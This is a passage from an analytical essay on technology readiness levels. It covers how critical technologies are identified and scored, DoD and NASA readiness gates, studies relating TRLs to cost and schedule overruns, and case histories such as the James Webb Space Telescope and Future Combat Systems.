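Choosing the critical technologies can matter more than scoring them, because anything left off the list gets no score. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. The manager usually starts from a *work breakdown structure*, which divides the product into successively smaller parts, and asks two sets of questions about each technology. The technical questions include whether anyone has modified the technology and whether it will operate somewhere its designers did not intend. The program questions include whether a poor understanding of the technology could cause delays or extra costs. At least one "yes" in each set makes the technology a candidate for the list. The team then adds or removes items and records its reasons, including its reasons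 for leaving things out.

Familiar technologies are easy to leave off a list of critical technologies. In 2002, GAO found that the Army had not identified all the critical technologies in the Crusader, a new artillery system. DoD thought one reason was the Army's long experience with some of them. A list that is too long is also a problem, because it draws money away from the technologies that need the most work.

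Before scoring anything, the team agrees with the manager on what evidence would be sufficient. It then reviews test data, drawings and analyses, and GAO advises it to interview the people who ran the tests. The tested item and the test conditions both have to resemble the real ones closely enough. For example, the first plutonium samples at Los Alamos came from a particle accelerator and contained far less plutonium-240 than the reactor plutonium that the bomb would use, so early measurements made the gun design look better than it was.

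The team may agree on a score, ask for more evidence or, in unusual cases, conclude that it can't assign one. DoD admits that scoring is harder than it looks, because the definitions often don't fit the technology being scored. Evaluators then have to judge whether the engineers' results are equivalent to what the definition requires, and competent people can disagree.

The report gives the evidence for each score, with page references to the sources. Managers check the facts and respond in writing, and the team includes any major dissent in the report. If a technology is not mature enough, the program can switch to a more mature alternative, relax its requirements or write a *technology maturation plan*. The plan lists the remaining tasks, the results that would justify a higher score, the cost and schedule, the backup technologies, and the points at which the program would change course.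 The plan is more useful than the score for recognizing a defined engineering problem because it describes the work that remains.

Scores also go out of date. GAO's experts thought a score stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

### Readiness gates

Agencies use the scores mainly at readiness gates, before they commit large sums. Under US law, a major weapons program can't pass Milestone B, where full-scale development begins, until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. DoD interprets this as TRL 6. At Milestone C, where production begins, it expects TRL 7. Other agencies set different thresholds. The Department of Energy requires at least TRL 4 when it selects a general approach and TRL 7 when it fixes the project's scope, cost and schedule, according to *Technology Readiness Assessment*, a summary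 of the department's rules.

The Milestone B certification covers all of a program's critical technologies, so one immature technology can hold up the rest, much as a route becomes workable only when its slowest sub-problem is solved. The official can still issue a waiver if the plans for reducing the risk are good enough, and programs that meet urgent needs within two years may not need an assessment, since they are supposed to use proven technology.

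A technology can pass a gate and still go unused. MITRE lists four other kinds of readiness: whether manufacturers can produce the technology at an acceptable cost and scale, whether buyers have committed, whether it meets a funded requirement, and whether troops are willing and able to adopt it. In August 2025, the Department of Defense adopted a standard for human readiness levels because it had no comparable way to measure whether a technology was ready for its users (DoD, 2025).

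### TRL 6 as the official boundary

GAO's guide comes close to drawing a line between research and engineering at TRL 6. A critical technology that enters product development at that level or higher is "considered beyond the reliance of science and technology investment", and standard systems engineering is supposed to bring it to full maturity. Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) similarly write in NASA's guide to best practices that a technology that has reached TRL 6 is roughly as risky as a new design that uses standard engineering practice.

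There is a good argument for putting the line there. By TRL 6, a prototype close to the final product in weight and performance has worked under the stresses that engineers expected to cause trouble, so they have much less reason to doubt that the technology can work at all. Most of the remaining work should be familiar, such as refining the design, fitting the parts together and making the product reliable.

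But the line is partly administrative. In the US defense budget, "science and technology" covers basic research, applied research and the early development of technologies. When a technology moves beyond that category, its funding usually comes from a different part of the budget. The move shows that officials no longer treat the technology as research, but they could be wrong about what work it still needs.

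GAO's advice is also more cautious than its statement about TRL 6. It prefers technologies to reach TRL 7 before product development begins, and it warns that a project with a lower score at its preliminary design review lacks a solid technical basis for its design. DoD also warns that unexpected failures after TRL 6 can cause delays and extra costs. The definition of TRL 6 can't establish how much uncertainty remains at that level, because that is an empirical question.

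Even a fully justified TRL 6 would meet only some of the conditions for a defined engineering problem. The requirements define success, and the prototype is good evidence that the method works. But the list of critical technologies could still be incomplete, and engineers might not be able to test the remaining fixes quickly enough to recover from a failure.

The more serious problem with using TRL 6 as a warning is that it can come very late. In 1961 nobody could have built a prototype of the lunar lander, let alone tested one in a relevant environment, yet the moon landing already came close to meeting all four conditions. If the list of critical technologies is sound and all of them have reached TRL 6, the goal is probably a defined engineering problem, but it may have become one years before they all reached that level.

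## How well readiness scores predict time and cost

If only standard engineering remains after TRL 6, programs that start with mature technology should stay close to their planned costs and schedules. GAO and several groups of researchers have checked this by comparing readiness scores with later costs and delays. Their samples are small, and their results on cost conflict. Their results on schedules, which matter more for warning time, are somewhat more consistent, but they support TRL 7 better than TRL 6 as the point after which only standard engineering remains.

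### GAO's comparison of weapons programs

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) reviewed 62 weapons programs worth more than $950 billion. GAO asked program offices what TRL each critical technology had reached when development began. It counted a technology as mature at TRL 7, but accepted TRL 6 for satellites because engineers can rarely test a prototype in space. It then compared each program's first full estimate of cost and schedule with its latest one.

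| Change since the first full estimate | Mature at the start | Immature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost, weighted by program cost | +2.6% | +32.3% |
| Development cost, simple average | +7% | +56% |
| Cost per unit, weighted by program cost | Under +1% | +30% |
| Cost per unit, simple average | +21% | +31% |
| Schedule | Under 1 month late | More than 20 months late |

GAO's headline figures are weighted averages, in which more expensive programs count more. A footnote gives the simple averages, which are worse for programs that started with mature technology. Their expected cost per unit was still 21% higher, on average, than first planned.

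The sample also includes only 37 of the 62 programs, those that had passed the start of development and had usable scores. About six of them (16%) had started with fully mature technology, so serious trouble in one or two of those six could have changed the result. GAO did not check most of the scores, and it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years earlier.

Many of the programs were also unfinished. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) says the mature group "finished practically on time and on budget", but GAO was comparing estimates, and the later estimates could still rise.

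GAO repeated the cost comparison using DoD's lower standard, TRL 6. About 12 programs met it, and their development costs had grown by 8.4%. These included the six or so programs that had reached TRL 7, so costs presumably grew by more than 8.4% in the programs that had reached only TRL 6. Their costs still probably grew much less than those of programs with less mature technology.

A year earlier, GAO had reviewed 52 programs and found that development costs grew 4.8% in programs with mature technology and 34.9% in programs without it. The similar results in the two years are only weak confirmation, because GAO reviews many of the same programs every year.

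### Attempts to confirm the pattern

Daniel Katz, a doctoral student at George Washington University, looked for the same relation with more formal statistics. In *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost*, a 2012 conference presentation, Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi started with 128 programs from GAO's reports. They removed ships and programs with too little data, which left 54, and chose 32 of those at random. Technology maturity at the start seemed to explain almost all the variation in delays up to the design review (R² of 0.988) and in growth in unit cost (R² of 0.991). R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for.

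Those values are too high to take literally, because Katz and his colleagues had grouped the programs by maturity, and a curve through a few group averages can fit almost perfectly even when individual programs vary widely. Other researchers had published similarly high values. In *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) report that the risk analyst Edmund Conrow reanalyzed two of those studies. He got an R² of 0.26 for changes in schedule with the data from one, and 0.52 and 0.02 with the data from the other after adjusting for the small number of data points.

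Conrow then joined Katz's group for a larger analysis of 37 weapon systems. In *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015) found that technology maturity was related to schedule changes during full-scale development but not to cost changes. The 2012 presentation had found a relation with cost. Design maturity, measured by the percentage of engineering drawings ready for release, was related to both schedule and cost changes.

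The schedule result applies to GAO's threshold of TRL 7. Katz found no evidence, in his dissertation of the same title, that meeting DoD's lower standard of TRL 6 affected cost or schedule. With only 37 systems, he could easily have missed a real effect. Still, this was the most direct test of TRL 6, the official boundary between research and engineering.

Fast (2014), in *Effectiveness of Competitive Prototyping and Preliminary Design Review Prior to Milestone B*, reached nearly the opposite result. Among 89 major programs that reported to Congress for 2011, he identified 33 that had demonstrated prototypes at TRL 6 and held an early design review before full-scale development. Unit costs were more likely to have fallen in these programs than in the other 56, but the programs were no less likely to be six months or more behind schedule. The 2012 data gave similar results. The comparison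 is rough, because some of the other 56 programs may have done the same things. Some delays also had nothing to do with technology. For example, a helicopter program missed its schedule because equipment for a new warship was three years late.

In *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs*, Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues (2021) studied smaller research programs, using a sample of 43 from the Air Force's research laboratories. Programs at TRL 6 or 7 were more likely to have above-average cost growth, but those at TRL 6 or higher were less likely to run late.

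Neither result is strong. Ritschel and colleagues ran 77 tests of TRLs against measures of performance. Five passed the usual 5% threshold, when about four would have passed by chance, and three of those five concerned the size of the contract. Only five programs were at TRL 6 or 7, so the cost result fails the small-sample rule they used to discard seven weaker results.

| Study | Programs | Threshold for maturity | Cost growth when mature | Delay when mature |
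|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2007 | 37 with scores | TRL 7 | Much lower | Much lower |
| Katz and colleagues, 2015 | 37 | TRL 7 | No relation found | Lower |
| Fast, 2014 | 89 | TRL 6 and early design review | Lower | No better |
| Ritschel and colleagues, 2021 | 43 | TRL 6 | Higher | Lower |

According to Olechowski and colleagues, another study (Azizian and others, 2011) found no significant correlation between conducting a technology readiness assessment and either the quality of the system or the performance of the program. This doesn't contradict GAO, because a program can learn from a careful assessment that its technology is immature and go ahead anyway. But it does suggest that the assessment does little good by itself.

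### Easier programs may get better scores

Even a large and reliable difference between the two groups would not prove that maturing the technology first prevents overruns, because programs that start with mature technology may be easier to begin with. An upgrade to an existing radar mostly uses parts that already work, whereas a new kind of aircraft needs several parts that nobody has built yet.

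Suppose ten programs are easy and overrun by 5%, ten are ambitious and overrun by 40%, and the maturity of their technology doesn't affect the overruns. If eight of the easy programs and two of the ambitious ones start with mature technology, the mature group will overrun by an average of 12% and the immature group by 33%. An auditor who saw only these averages might advise the ambitious programs to wait for TRL 7, even though waiting would not reduce their overruns.

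An unrealistic original estimate can confuse the comparison in the same way. GAO says program managers have an incentive to underestimate costs and suppress bad news, because their main task is to keep the program funded. A manager willing to start with unproven technology may also be willing to submit a budget that is too low. Part of the overrun would then come from the low budget rather than the unproven technology.

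Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing programs of similar ambition, but with about six mature programs there is little to compare. Fast doubts that officials can ever determine the true effect, and cites RAND researcher Jeffrey Drezner's point that nobody can observe the same program both with and without a prototype.

Confounding matters less to someone who only wants a forecast. A TRL could help predict delays even if a high score were only a sign that a program was easier. But this depends on the relation between scores and difficulty staying the same. In a field where ambitious projects can produce impressive demonstrations early, a high score might no longer indicate an easy project.

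### A forecast from 10,490 NASA projects

A probability for each date would be more useful to a planner than an average overrun. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs, built a model that gives such probabilities from NASA's public database of technology projects. Kyle Coughlin describes the model in the *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics* (March 2026), which is published by ICEAA, a professional association of cost estimators.

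In January 2025 the database listed 18,953 projects, of which 12,163 had usable dates and TRLs. Coughlin fitted the model to the 10,490 that had finished at a higher TRL than they started at. Another 854 had been canceled or finished without gaining a level. He therefore multiplied every probability by 0.924, roughly the share of ended projects that had made progress.

In the model, the time for each step up the scale is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Most steps are fairly short and a few take very long. Coughlin gives a project at TRL 2 a 41% chance of reaching TRL 5 within two years. A manager would have to plan for 8.5 years to be 90% confident of reaching it.

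Recalculating from the published parameters gives results close to both figures and shows how wide the forecast is. The mean logarithm of the time in days, *μ*, is 5.4565 for the step from TRL 2 to 3, 5.015 for 3 to 4 and 5.348 for 4 to 5. The standard deviation of the logarithm, *σ*, is 1.0513 for every step. The first step therefore has a median of 234 days, but in about a third of cases it takes less than 82 days or more than 670.

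The average time for a step is *m* = exp(*μ* + *σ*²/2), which gives 407, 262 and 365 days, or *M* = 1,034 days in total. The variance of each step is *m*²(exp(*σ*²) − 1), and the three add up to *V* ≈ 743,000. Coughlin approximates the total time by another lognormal with the same mean and variance. Its parameters are

*S*² = ln(1 + *V*/*M*²) ≈ 0.527, so *S* ≈ 0.726, and *U* = ln *M* − *S*²/2 ≈ 6.678.

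The chance of reaching TRL 5 within *t* days is then 0.924 × Φ((ln *t* − *U*)/*S*), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Recalculated in this way, the forecast is:

| Time allowed | Chance of reaching TRL 5 from TRL 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% |
| 2 years | 42% |
| 5 years | 81% |
| 8.9 years | 90% |
| No limit | 92.4% |

Among projects that succeed, the middle 80% take from about ten months to five and a half years. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability should look at the short end of that range, rather than the long end a project manager would use to avoid disappointment. There is about a one in eight chance that advancing three levels takes less than a year.

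The date for 90% confidence is very sensitive to the assumed failure rate. It would be 5.5 years with no allowance for failure, and it is 8.9 years if 7.6% of projects fail. If 9% failed, it would be about 11.5 years, and if 10% or more failed, the model would never reach 90%. The date moves this much because, with failures included, the model reaches 90% only when nearly all the projects that will eventually succeed have done so.

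The true failure rate for a three-level advance could easily be that high. In these data, a project meant to reach TRL 5 that stopped at TRL 3 counts as a success, because it gained a level. NASA also funds many projects for fixed periods, so a recorded duration may partly measure the length of a contract.

Coughlin tested the model by fitting it to four-fifths of the completed projects and predicting the rest, then repeating this for each fifth. The share of projects that fell inside the predicted ranges was within about 10% of the expected share. That is a good result for a model whose only inputs are a project's starting and final TRLs, but accurate ranges can still be too wide to plan with. The model is weakest near the top of the scale because fewer than 1,000 data points are at TRLs 7, 8 and 9 combined.

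### The tiltrotor and the drop at TRL 6

El-Khoury and Kenley examined whether uncertainty about the remaining time falls as the TRL rises. They used data on 19 aeronautical technologies, which researchers at NASA's Langley center had collected in 1999 by interviewing staff. The data stop at TRL 6 for seven of the technologies and continue to TRL 9 for the other 12.

For those 12, El-Khoury and Kenley calculated the standard deviation of the time remaining until TRL 9. It was more than ten years at every level up to TRL 5, fell to 5.6 years at TRL 6, and kept falling after that. They took this as support for GAO's advice to wait for TRL 7, but the sharpest fall comes one level earlier, at the official boundary between research and engineering. This looks like good evidence that something important changes there.

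One technology produces almost all of that fall. The tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft such as the V-22 Osprey take off like a helicopter and cruise like an airplane, took 22 years to go from TRL 5 to TRL 6. No other technology in the data took more than six years over that step. El-Khoury and Kenley identify the tiltrotor as an outlier but keep it in this calculation. Recalculating the standard deviations from their published table, with and without it, gives these results:

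| Starting level | Spread of time to TRL 9, all 12 technologies | Spread without the tiltrotor |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 3 | 10.7 years | 5.3 years |
| TRL 4 | 10.7 years | 4.9 years |
| TRL 5 | 10.8 years | 4.6 years |
| TRL 6 | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| TRL 7 | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| TRL 8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |

Without the tiltrotor, the spread falls by only about 0.2 years between TRL 5 and TRL 6. It falls most between TRL 7 and TRL 8.

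The tiltrotor still matters because its 22-year delay was real, and a forecast that rules out such delays is too confident. But one technology can't show at which TRL uncertainty usually drops. If the tiltrotor had been stuck between TRL 6 and TRL 7 instead, the same calculation would have put the sharp drop at TRL 7.

The table also shows how much time can remain after TRL 6. The Surface Movement Advisor, an airport traffic tool, needed another 1.3 years to reach TRL 9, while the supercritical wing, which reduces drag near the speed of sound, needed 14. About 44% of the 12 technologies' combined development time came after TRL 6, or about 45% without the tiltrotor.

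Experts who compared the levels directly also rated TRL 6 as far less mature than TRL 9. Conrow asked them how much more mature each level was than each of the others and fitted a curve to their answers. On his adjusted scale, TRL 6 scores about 2.9 and TRL 9 about 9.1. El-Khoury and Kenley object, reasonably, that "maturity" is too vague for such ratios to mean much, but the answers hardly support treating TRL 6 as nearly finished.

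In the NASA data, technologies that moved quickly through the first few levels tended to keep moving quickly until TRL 5. For example, the logarithms of the times for the steps from TRL 2 to 3 and from TRL 3 to 4 had a correlation of 0.91. But the times for the steps after TRL 6 had little relation to the times for the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because a different group usually takes over at that point to turn the laboratory project into a working product.

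They also tried to predict each step from the steps before it. Their best method reduced the typical forecast error by 15% compared with using the median time, and every method did worse on the last steps. They recommend using the median until someone has tested the alternatives on more data.

A larger dataset, covering 582 Army technologies, adds less evidence than its size suggests. El-Khoury and Kenley collected dates from briefing charts and found that the times for separate steps differed significantly from the time for two steps together. This result was nearly certain, since two steps together take longer than either one alone. The dates were also planners' projections, so El-Khoury had to add random variation to imitate real delays.

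### Technologies that never finished

The NASA interviews covered only technologies that reached at least TRL 6, which creates a selection effect. Suppose ten technologies start at TRL 3, five reach TRL 9 in four years and the other five never do. A researcher who studies only the five successes will report that going from TRL 3 to TRL 9 takes four years, but can't tell from that data that someone choosing a technology at TRL 3 has only a 50% chance of reaching TRL 9.

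The effect is hard to avoid even with detailed records. For *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) collected about 50,000 data points on some 400 components of US nuclear weapons. Most of their early data came from two modernization programs near completion and one about halfway through. The components that made the programs late were the most likely to be missing. They warn that the components that had already reached TRL 7 or 8 were probably the easier ones, so their estimated times are too short.

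Coughlin's model has a milder form of the problem. It accounts for projects that failed, but it leaves out about 800 that were still active. Slow projects stay active longer, so excluding active projects makes the typical project look faster than it is.

This bias leads managers to break promises and safety planners to warn too early. Warning too early is usually less harmful than warning too late, although repeated false alarms make people stop listening.

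Forecasts for single technologies are also little help in predicting when a system that needs many of them will be ready. Metcalf and colleagues write that a typical weapon modernization has 30 to 50 major components, and that the slowest 5 to 20% determine how late the program is. If each of 30 components independently had a 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 30 would be is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A dangerous capability that needs only one or two more advances doesn't have that source of delay, so the records of large weapons programs could make it look further away than it is.

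## How readiness scoring has failed, and the repairs proposed

Case histories are more useful than an average over dozens of programs for working out why scoring failed in any one of them. Some programs had low scores that were correct, and officials went ahead anyway. A few met the required scores and still ran years late, for reasons that no TRL measures. Others had scores that were too high, and these are the only programs that more careful scoring would have helped.

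### Low scores that did not stop anyone

Future Combat Systems was the US Army's plan for a lighter, faster force, with 14 weapon systems and a network to connect them. By March 2008 the program had spent five years and $12 billion, about half its development schedule and budget, and GAO reported that 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature. DoD canceled it in 2011. GAO also blames the program's cost, the Army's acquisition strategy and weak oversight, so mature technology alone might not have saved it.

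Some of the 42 technologies may have met DoD's standard of TRL 6, which is lower than GAO's standard of TRL 7. Even so, the existing scale was fine enough to show the problem, but officials had no strong reason to act on the scores. Congress did not require certification at Milestone B until 2006, three years after the Army had begun full-scale development.

Immature technology has since become common in the *middle tier of acquisition*, which DoD created to speed up programs. A program on this route can skip many of the usual reviews if it can build a prototype or field equipment within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies, some of them at TRL 3 or 4. Two hypersonic weapons that started this way, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack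 Cruise Missile, are each at least a year late in moving to the next stage.

The managers of these programs broke no rule. DoD's policy says the route is not for programs that mainly develop technology, but it sets no minimum TRL. GAO recommended that DoD either require mature technologies at the start or develop the immature ones separately, and DoD agreed. GAO contrasts these programs with the F-15EX fighter, which started with critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison favors the F-15EX because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

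Another remedy is to make exceptions harder to get. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed engineers and managers about TRLs and found that the oil company BP requires a written report and 15 signatures before a project can pass a readiness gate with a technology below the required level. DoD leaves the decision to one senior official. The other organizations in the study had no formal procedure, although projects often reach a gate with a technology that isn't ready. Collecting 15 signatures slows a project down, but it may not improve the decision, since the last person to sign may assume that the other 14 have checked.

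A project with a backup technology can more easily act on a low score, because it can continue without the part that failed. A NASA manager told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency considers a backup best practice but doesn't require one, and that many projects don't develop one.

### Scores that were too high

In 2002 GAO judged that the Army had overestimated the maturity of the Crusader artillery system's critical technologies and had left some of them off its list. It warned that the Army was about to commit to product development too early. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld canceled the Crusader that May, mainly because he wanted lighter weapons. The cancellation left the disagreement between GAO and the Army unresolved, because nobody found out whether the technologies would have caused the overruns GAO expected.

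A weather satellite program provides firmer evidence because testing changed a technology's score. DoD and the Department of Commerce committed to building the National Polar-orbiting Operational Environmental Satellite System when only one of its 14 critical technologies was mature. The contractor then did more verification testing and found that one technology was less mature than everyone had thought. The estimated cost roughly doubled, and the White House broke up the program in 2010. GAO attributes the trouble to immature technology and optimistic cost estimates.

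A TRL should not fall unless the intended use changes. If further testing lowers it for the same use, the original evidence must have been weaker than the assessors believed. They may have accepted a test that was too easy, or an analysis in place of a test. Outsiders who see only the number can't tell whether a TRL 6 is well supported.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA identified ten critical technologies for the James Webb Space Telescope, including lightweight mirrors that work at very low temperatures and a refrigerator for one of the instruments. Independent reviewers accepted nine as mature in January 2007 and the tenth, the refrigerator, that April. In 2008 NASA committed to a cost of about $5 billion and a launch in 2014. The telescope launched in December 2021 and cost nearly $10 billion.

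In October 2010 an independent panel led by the engineer John Casani concluded that budgeting and management, not technical performance, had caused the Webb telescope's overruns up to then. The budget NASA approved in 2008 had too little money in reserve, so managers postponed work when problems came up, and the postponed work then cost more. On that account, Webb is a clear example of a program that met its readiness scores and overran anyway.

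The later delays are harder to explain this way. The refrigerator's compressor ran behind schedule for years after 2011. In 2017 workers folded and unfolded the telescope's sunshield, which has five layers, each the size of a tennis court, and found tears in it. The following year fasteners came loose from its cover during a test. It was reasonable for the reviewers in 2007 to assess the sunshield's membrane material, but a good membrane doesn't guarantee that people can fold the full-size shield without tearing it.

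Webb's scores may also have been a little generous. In a consultant's slide presentation, *Applying System Readiness Levels to Cost Estimates*, Malone (2022) notes that a mid-program assessment showed progress, but a re-evaluation then showed less. So Webb mostly, but not entirely, fits the pattern of a program that met its scores and still overran.

The Navy based its Constellation-class frigate on a European warship already in service, then changed the design so much that it stayed unstable for years. In November 2025 the Navy cut the program from 20 ships to two. TRLs give little warning of an unstable design, because every component can work while the drawings that show how they fit together keep changing. The frigate is consistent with the finding by Katz and his colleagues that design maturity was related to both cost and schedule.

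### Fifteen complaints from users

Olechowski and colleagues (2015) interviewed 19 people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, where they spoke to hardware managers. They sorted what they heard into 15 challenges. In *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) then asked a larger group which challenges mattered most. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five challenges and picked the most and least critical in each set. Every challenge appeared five times, so its score from one person could range from −5 to +5. The table gives each challenge's average score among the 113 people who finished.

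| Challenge | What users find difficult | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | A change in one component forces changes in others | +1.83 |
| Interface maturity | Nobody scores the connections between components | +1.47 |
| Changed environment or part | It is unclear how to rescore a proven system after a small change | +1.30 |
| Overall maturity | There is no good score for a whole system | +0.88 |
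| Likelihood of progress | Estimates of whether a technology will advance are guesses | +0.35 |
| Imprecise scale | Words such as "demonstrated" have several meanings | +0.35 |
| Effort to progress | The score gives no cost or time for the next level | +0.26 |
| Scope | Assessing everything is expensive, and assessing less may miss a risk | +0.24 |
| Subjectivity | Assessors disagree or have a stake in the result | +0.15 |
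| Matching gates to levels | It is unclear which TRL to require at which stage | −0.23 |
| Waivers | There is no agreed basis for letting an unready technology through | −0.81 |
| Acting on results | A list of scores does not show what to fix first | −0.82 |
| Backup plans | Assessments rarely cover alternatives | −0.84 |
| Product roadmaps | It is hard to match slow technologies to yearly products | −1.47 |
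| Display | Hundreds of scores are hard to read | −2.67 |

The top four challenges all concern whole systems instead of single components. This may partly reflect who answered, since systems engineers might be expected to focus on system-level problems. The researchers recruited mainly through the International Council on Systems Engineering, and 76% of respondents were members. The invitation went to about 5,370 members, but the survey received only 190 responses, including some from people who found it elsewhere. The scores in the middle of the table are too close together, and individual answers too varied, to rank those challenges confidently.

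Still, the same four problems ranked highest when Tomaschek and colleagues divided the respondents into different groups. Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues later combined the interviews and the survey in *Technology readiness levels* (2020). They noted that these problems remained the most critical to users even though other researchers had already proposed ways to deal with them.

### Scoring the connections between components

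A TRL applies to one component, but failures often occur at the interfaces between components. A BP technology manager with 18 years in the industry told Olechowski and colleagues that poor handling of interfaces had caused many of the big mistakes the manager had seen. An engineer at Alstom, which makes power systems, did not consider a technology ready unless it worked with whatever surrounded it.

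In 2006 researchers at the Stevens Institute of Technology proposed adding an *integration readiness level*, which scores each connection between two components from 1 to 9. At level 1, engineers have identified the interface. At level 7 they have verified that the two components work together, and at level 9 the connection has worked in real missions. A *system readiness level* combines these scores with the TRLs.

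Malone sets out the arithmetic. Divide every score by 9, so that 1 is the maximum. Let *r*ⱼ be the resulting readiness of component *j*, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be the readiness of its connection to component *i*, with *c*ᵢᵢ = 1 and *c*ᵢⱼ = 0 where two components don't connect. If component *i* has *n*ᵢ connections, counting the one to itself, its score is

*S*ᵢ = (1/*n*ᵢ) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ*r*ⱼ.

The system's score is the average of the *S*ᵢ.

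Suppose a system has four parts, each connected to all the others. If every part is at TRL 7 and every connection is at level 7, each part scores (7/9 + 3 × 7/9 × 7/9)/4 ≈ 0.65, and so does the system. If instead three of the parts and the connections among them are at level 9, while the fourth part is at TRL 3 and its connections are at level 3, the three finished parts score (3 + 1/3 × 1/3)/4 ≈ 0.78 each and the unfinished part scores (3 × 1/3 + 1/3)/4 ≈ 0.33. The system's score is the average of the four, 0.67, which is slightly higher than in the first case.

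| System | Lowest TRL | System readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Four parts at TRL 7 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Three parts at TRL 9, one at TRL 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Nine parts at TRL 9, one at TRL 3 | 3 | 0.85 |

The system with a part that has never been tested outside the laboratory gets a slightly better score than one whose parts have all worked as prototypes in an operational environment. Adding six more finished parts raises the score to 0.85, although the unfinished part is no closer to working. In Malone's table, scores from 0.80 to 0.89 correspond to production.

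Engineers can find weak areas by looking at the scores for the separate parts, where 0.33 stands out, and Malone recommends the method partly for this reason. For Webb in 2017, he calculated a system readiness of 0.76. The sunshield had the lowest score of the five main elements, 0.69, and later caused delays. The separate scores were useful here, but the average added little to them.

The calculation also can't correct TRLs that were scored too high. Malone's 2017 figures put Webb's spacecraft and ground systems at TRL 9 four years before the telescope launched. Some of the equipment had presumably worked on other spacecraft, but NASA's guidance allows TRL 9 only when the unit, configuration and environment are all identical.

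Others have objected to the mathematics. According to Olechowski and colleagues, the engineers Hernando Jimenez and Dimitri Mavris criticize the averaging, doubt that the integration scale suits every kind of system, and reject the assumption that a component's readiness is independent of its connections. That last assumption is hard to defend because engineers can't fully verify a connection to a component they haven't built. A team at John Deere tried to use the method on a project and gave up when the calculations did not work. A NASA technologist said that everybody wanted a system readiness level but nobody had come up with a useful one. GAO, however, reports that several development programs have used the method successfully, though it has a much shorter record than TRLs.

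Jimenez and Mavris propose making integration part of each TRL's definition instead, so that a component could not advance until it worked with the components it connects to. This avoids the averaging, but assessors would need to know the rest of the system early, when designers may still be changing it.

A simpler method is to give the system the TRL of its least mature component. This *weakest link* rule would correctly put the second and third systems in the table at TRL 3, but it can also cause needless alarm. A BP engineering manager described a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. It needed new valves, which were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them under the sea, so the rule would put the whole device at TRL 3. BP could have quickly raised the valves to TRL 5 by testing them in a pressure chamber. Olechowski and colleagues doubt that any single number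 can describe a complex system and suggest better displays of all the scores. However, survey respondents ranked display as the least critical of the 15 challenges.

### Steps of unequal size

The valves needed little work to climb two levels, while the tiltrotor took 22 years to climb one. These uneven steps are another reason to distrust system readiness levels, which treat TRL 6 as twice as ready as TRL 3.

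One repair is to replace the level numbers with measured values, as in Conrow's adjusted scale, which was built from experts' comparisons of the levels. IEEE TEMS's *The TRL Scale*, a briefing from an engineering management society, describes a scoring system based on the average effort needed to get from one level to another, which managers can use to estimate resources and compare similar projects.

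An average is useful to someone funding a hundred projects, but it may be badly wrong for a single technology, as it would have been for both the valves and the tiltrotor. The effort also depends on the field. A software team can often repeat a failed test the same afternoon, whereas a satellite team may wait years for a launch. Scales of average effort therefore improve the arithmetic, but a planner can't use them to tell whether a particular technology is stuck.

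### Scoring the difficulty ahead

In 1998 Mankins proposed the *research and development degree of difficulty*, a five-point scale of how hard it is to move a technology from its current TRL to the one it needs. The scale runs from 1, for easy work, to 5, for work that requires a fundamental breakthrough.

That top level comes closer than anything in the TRL definitions to identifying whether a goal still needs a discovery. A technology at TRL 3 with a difficulty of 1, such as the BP valves, may need only a few months of routine testing to reach a much higher TRL. A technology at TRL 5 with a difficulty of 5 has passed more realistic tests, but completing it is not a defined engineering problem.

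NASA's advancement degree of difficulty is more detailed, because assessors base their estimates on questions about design and analysis, manufacturing, software development, testing and operations. Their answers can expose a specific obstacle that a single difficulty score would not identify, such as a part that works but that no factory can make.

Olechowski and colleagues found that neither scale was popular in industry, and that even NASA did not consistently measure the effort needed to reach the next level. BP used a rougher measure of this effort. For one project with more than 500 scored components, managers received a bar chart that divided the components at each TRL into low, medium and high difficulty. Alstom used TRLs as one input when estimating whether a technology would succeed, then plotted the estimate against the expected commercial reward.

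The main objection to these scales, as to any forecast, is that assessors have to take an engineer's word, or a rival engineer's, that the next step needs no new idea. The people who know the work best often need the project to continue. Before the summer of 1944, many people at Los Alamos would have given a low difficulty score to the plutonium gun, which was abandoned that summer.

Agencies could test the forecasts by recording them and comparing them with what happened. If half the technologies with a difficulty of 1 got stuck, managers would learn to ignore that score. But an agency needs many consistent estimates to do this, and few organizations seem to be collecting them. In the survey, opinions varied more about the importance of measuring effort than about most other challenges. Some engineers may already have good informal estimates and see no need for a scale.

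### Judgment and pressure

Two honest assessors can read the same definition differently. A risk manager at Bombardier described reviews in which one person asked for a physical test while another thought a simulation was enough. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale. Some of this variation is useful, since a turbine and a circuit board need different tests, but it makes scores from different divisions hard to compare.

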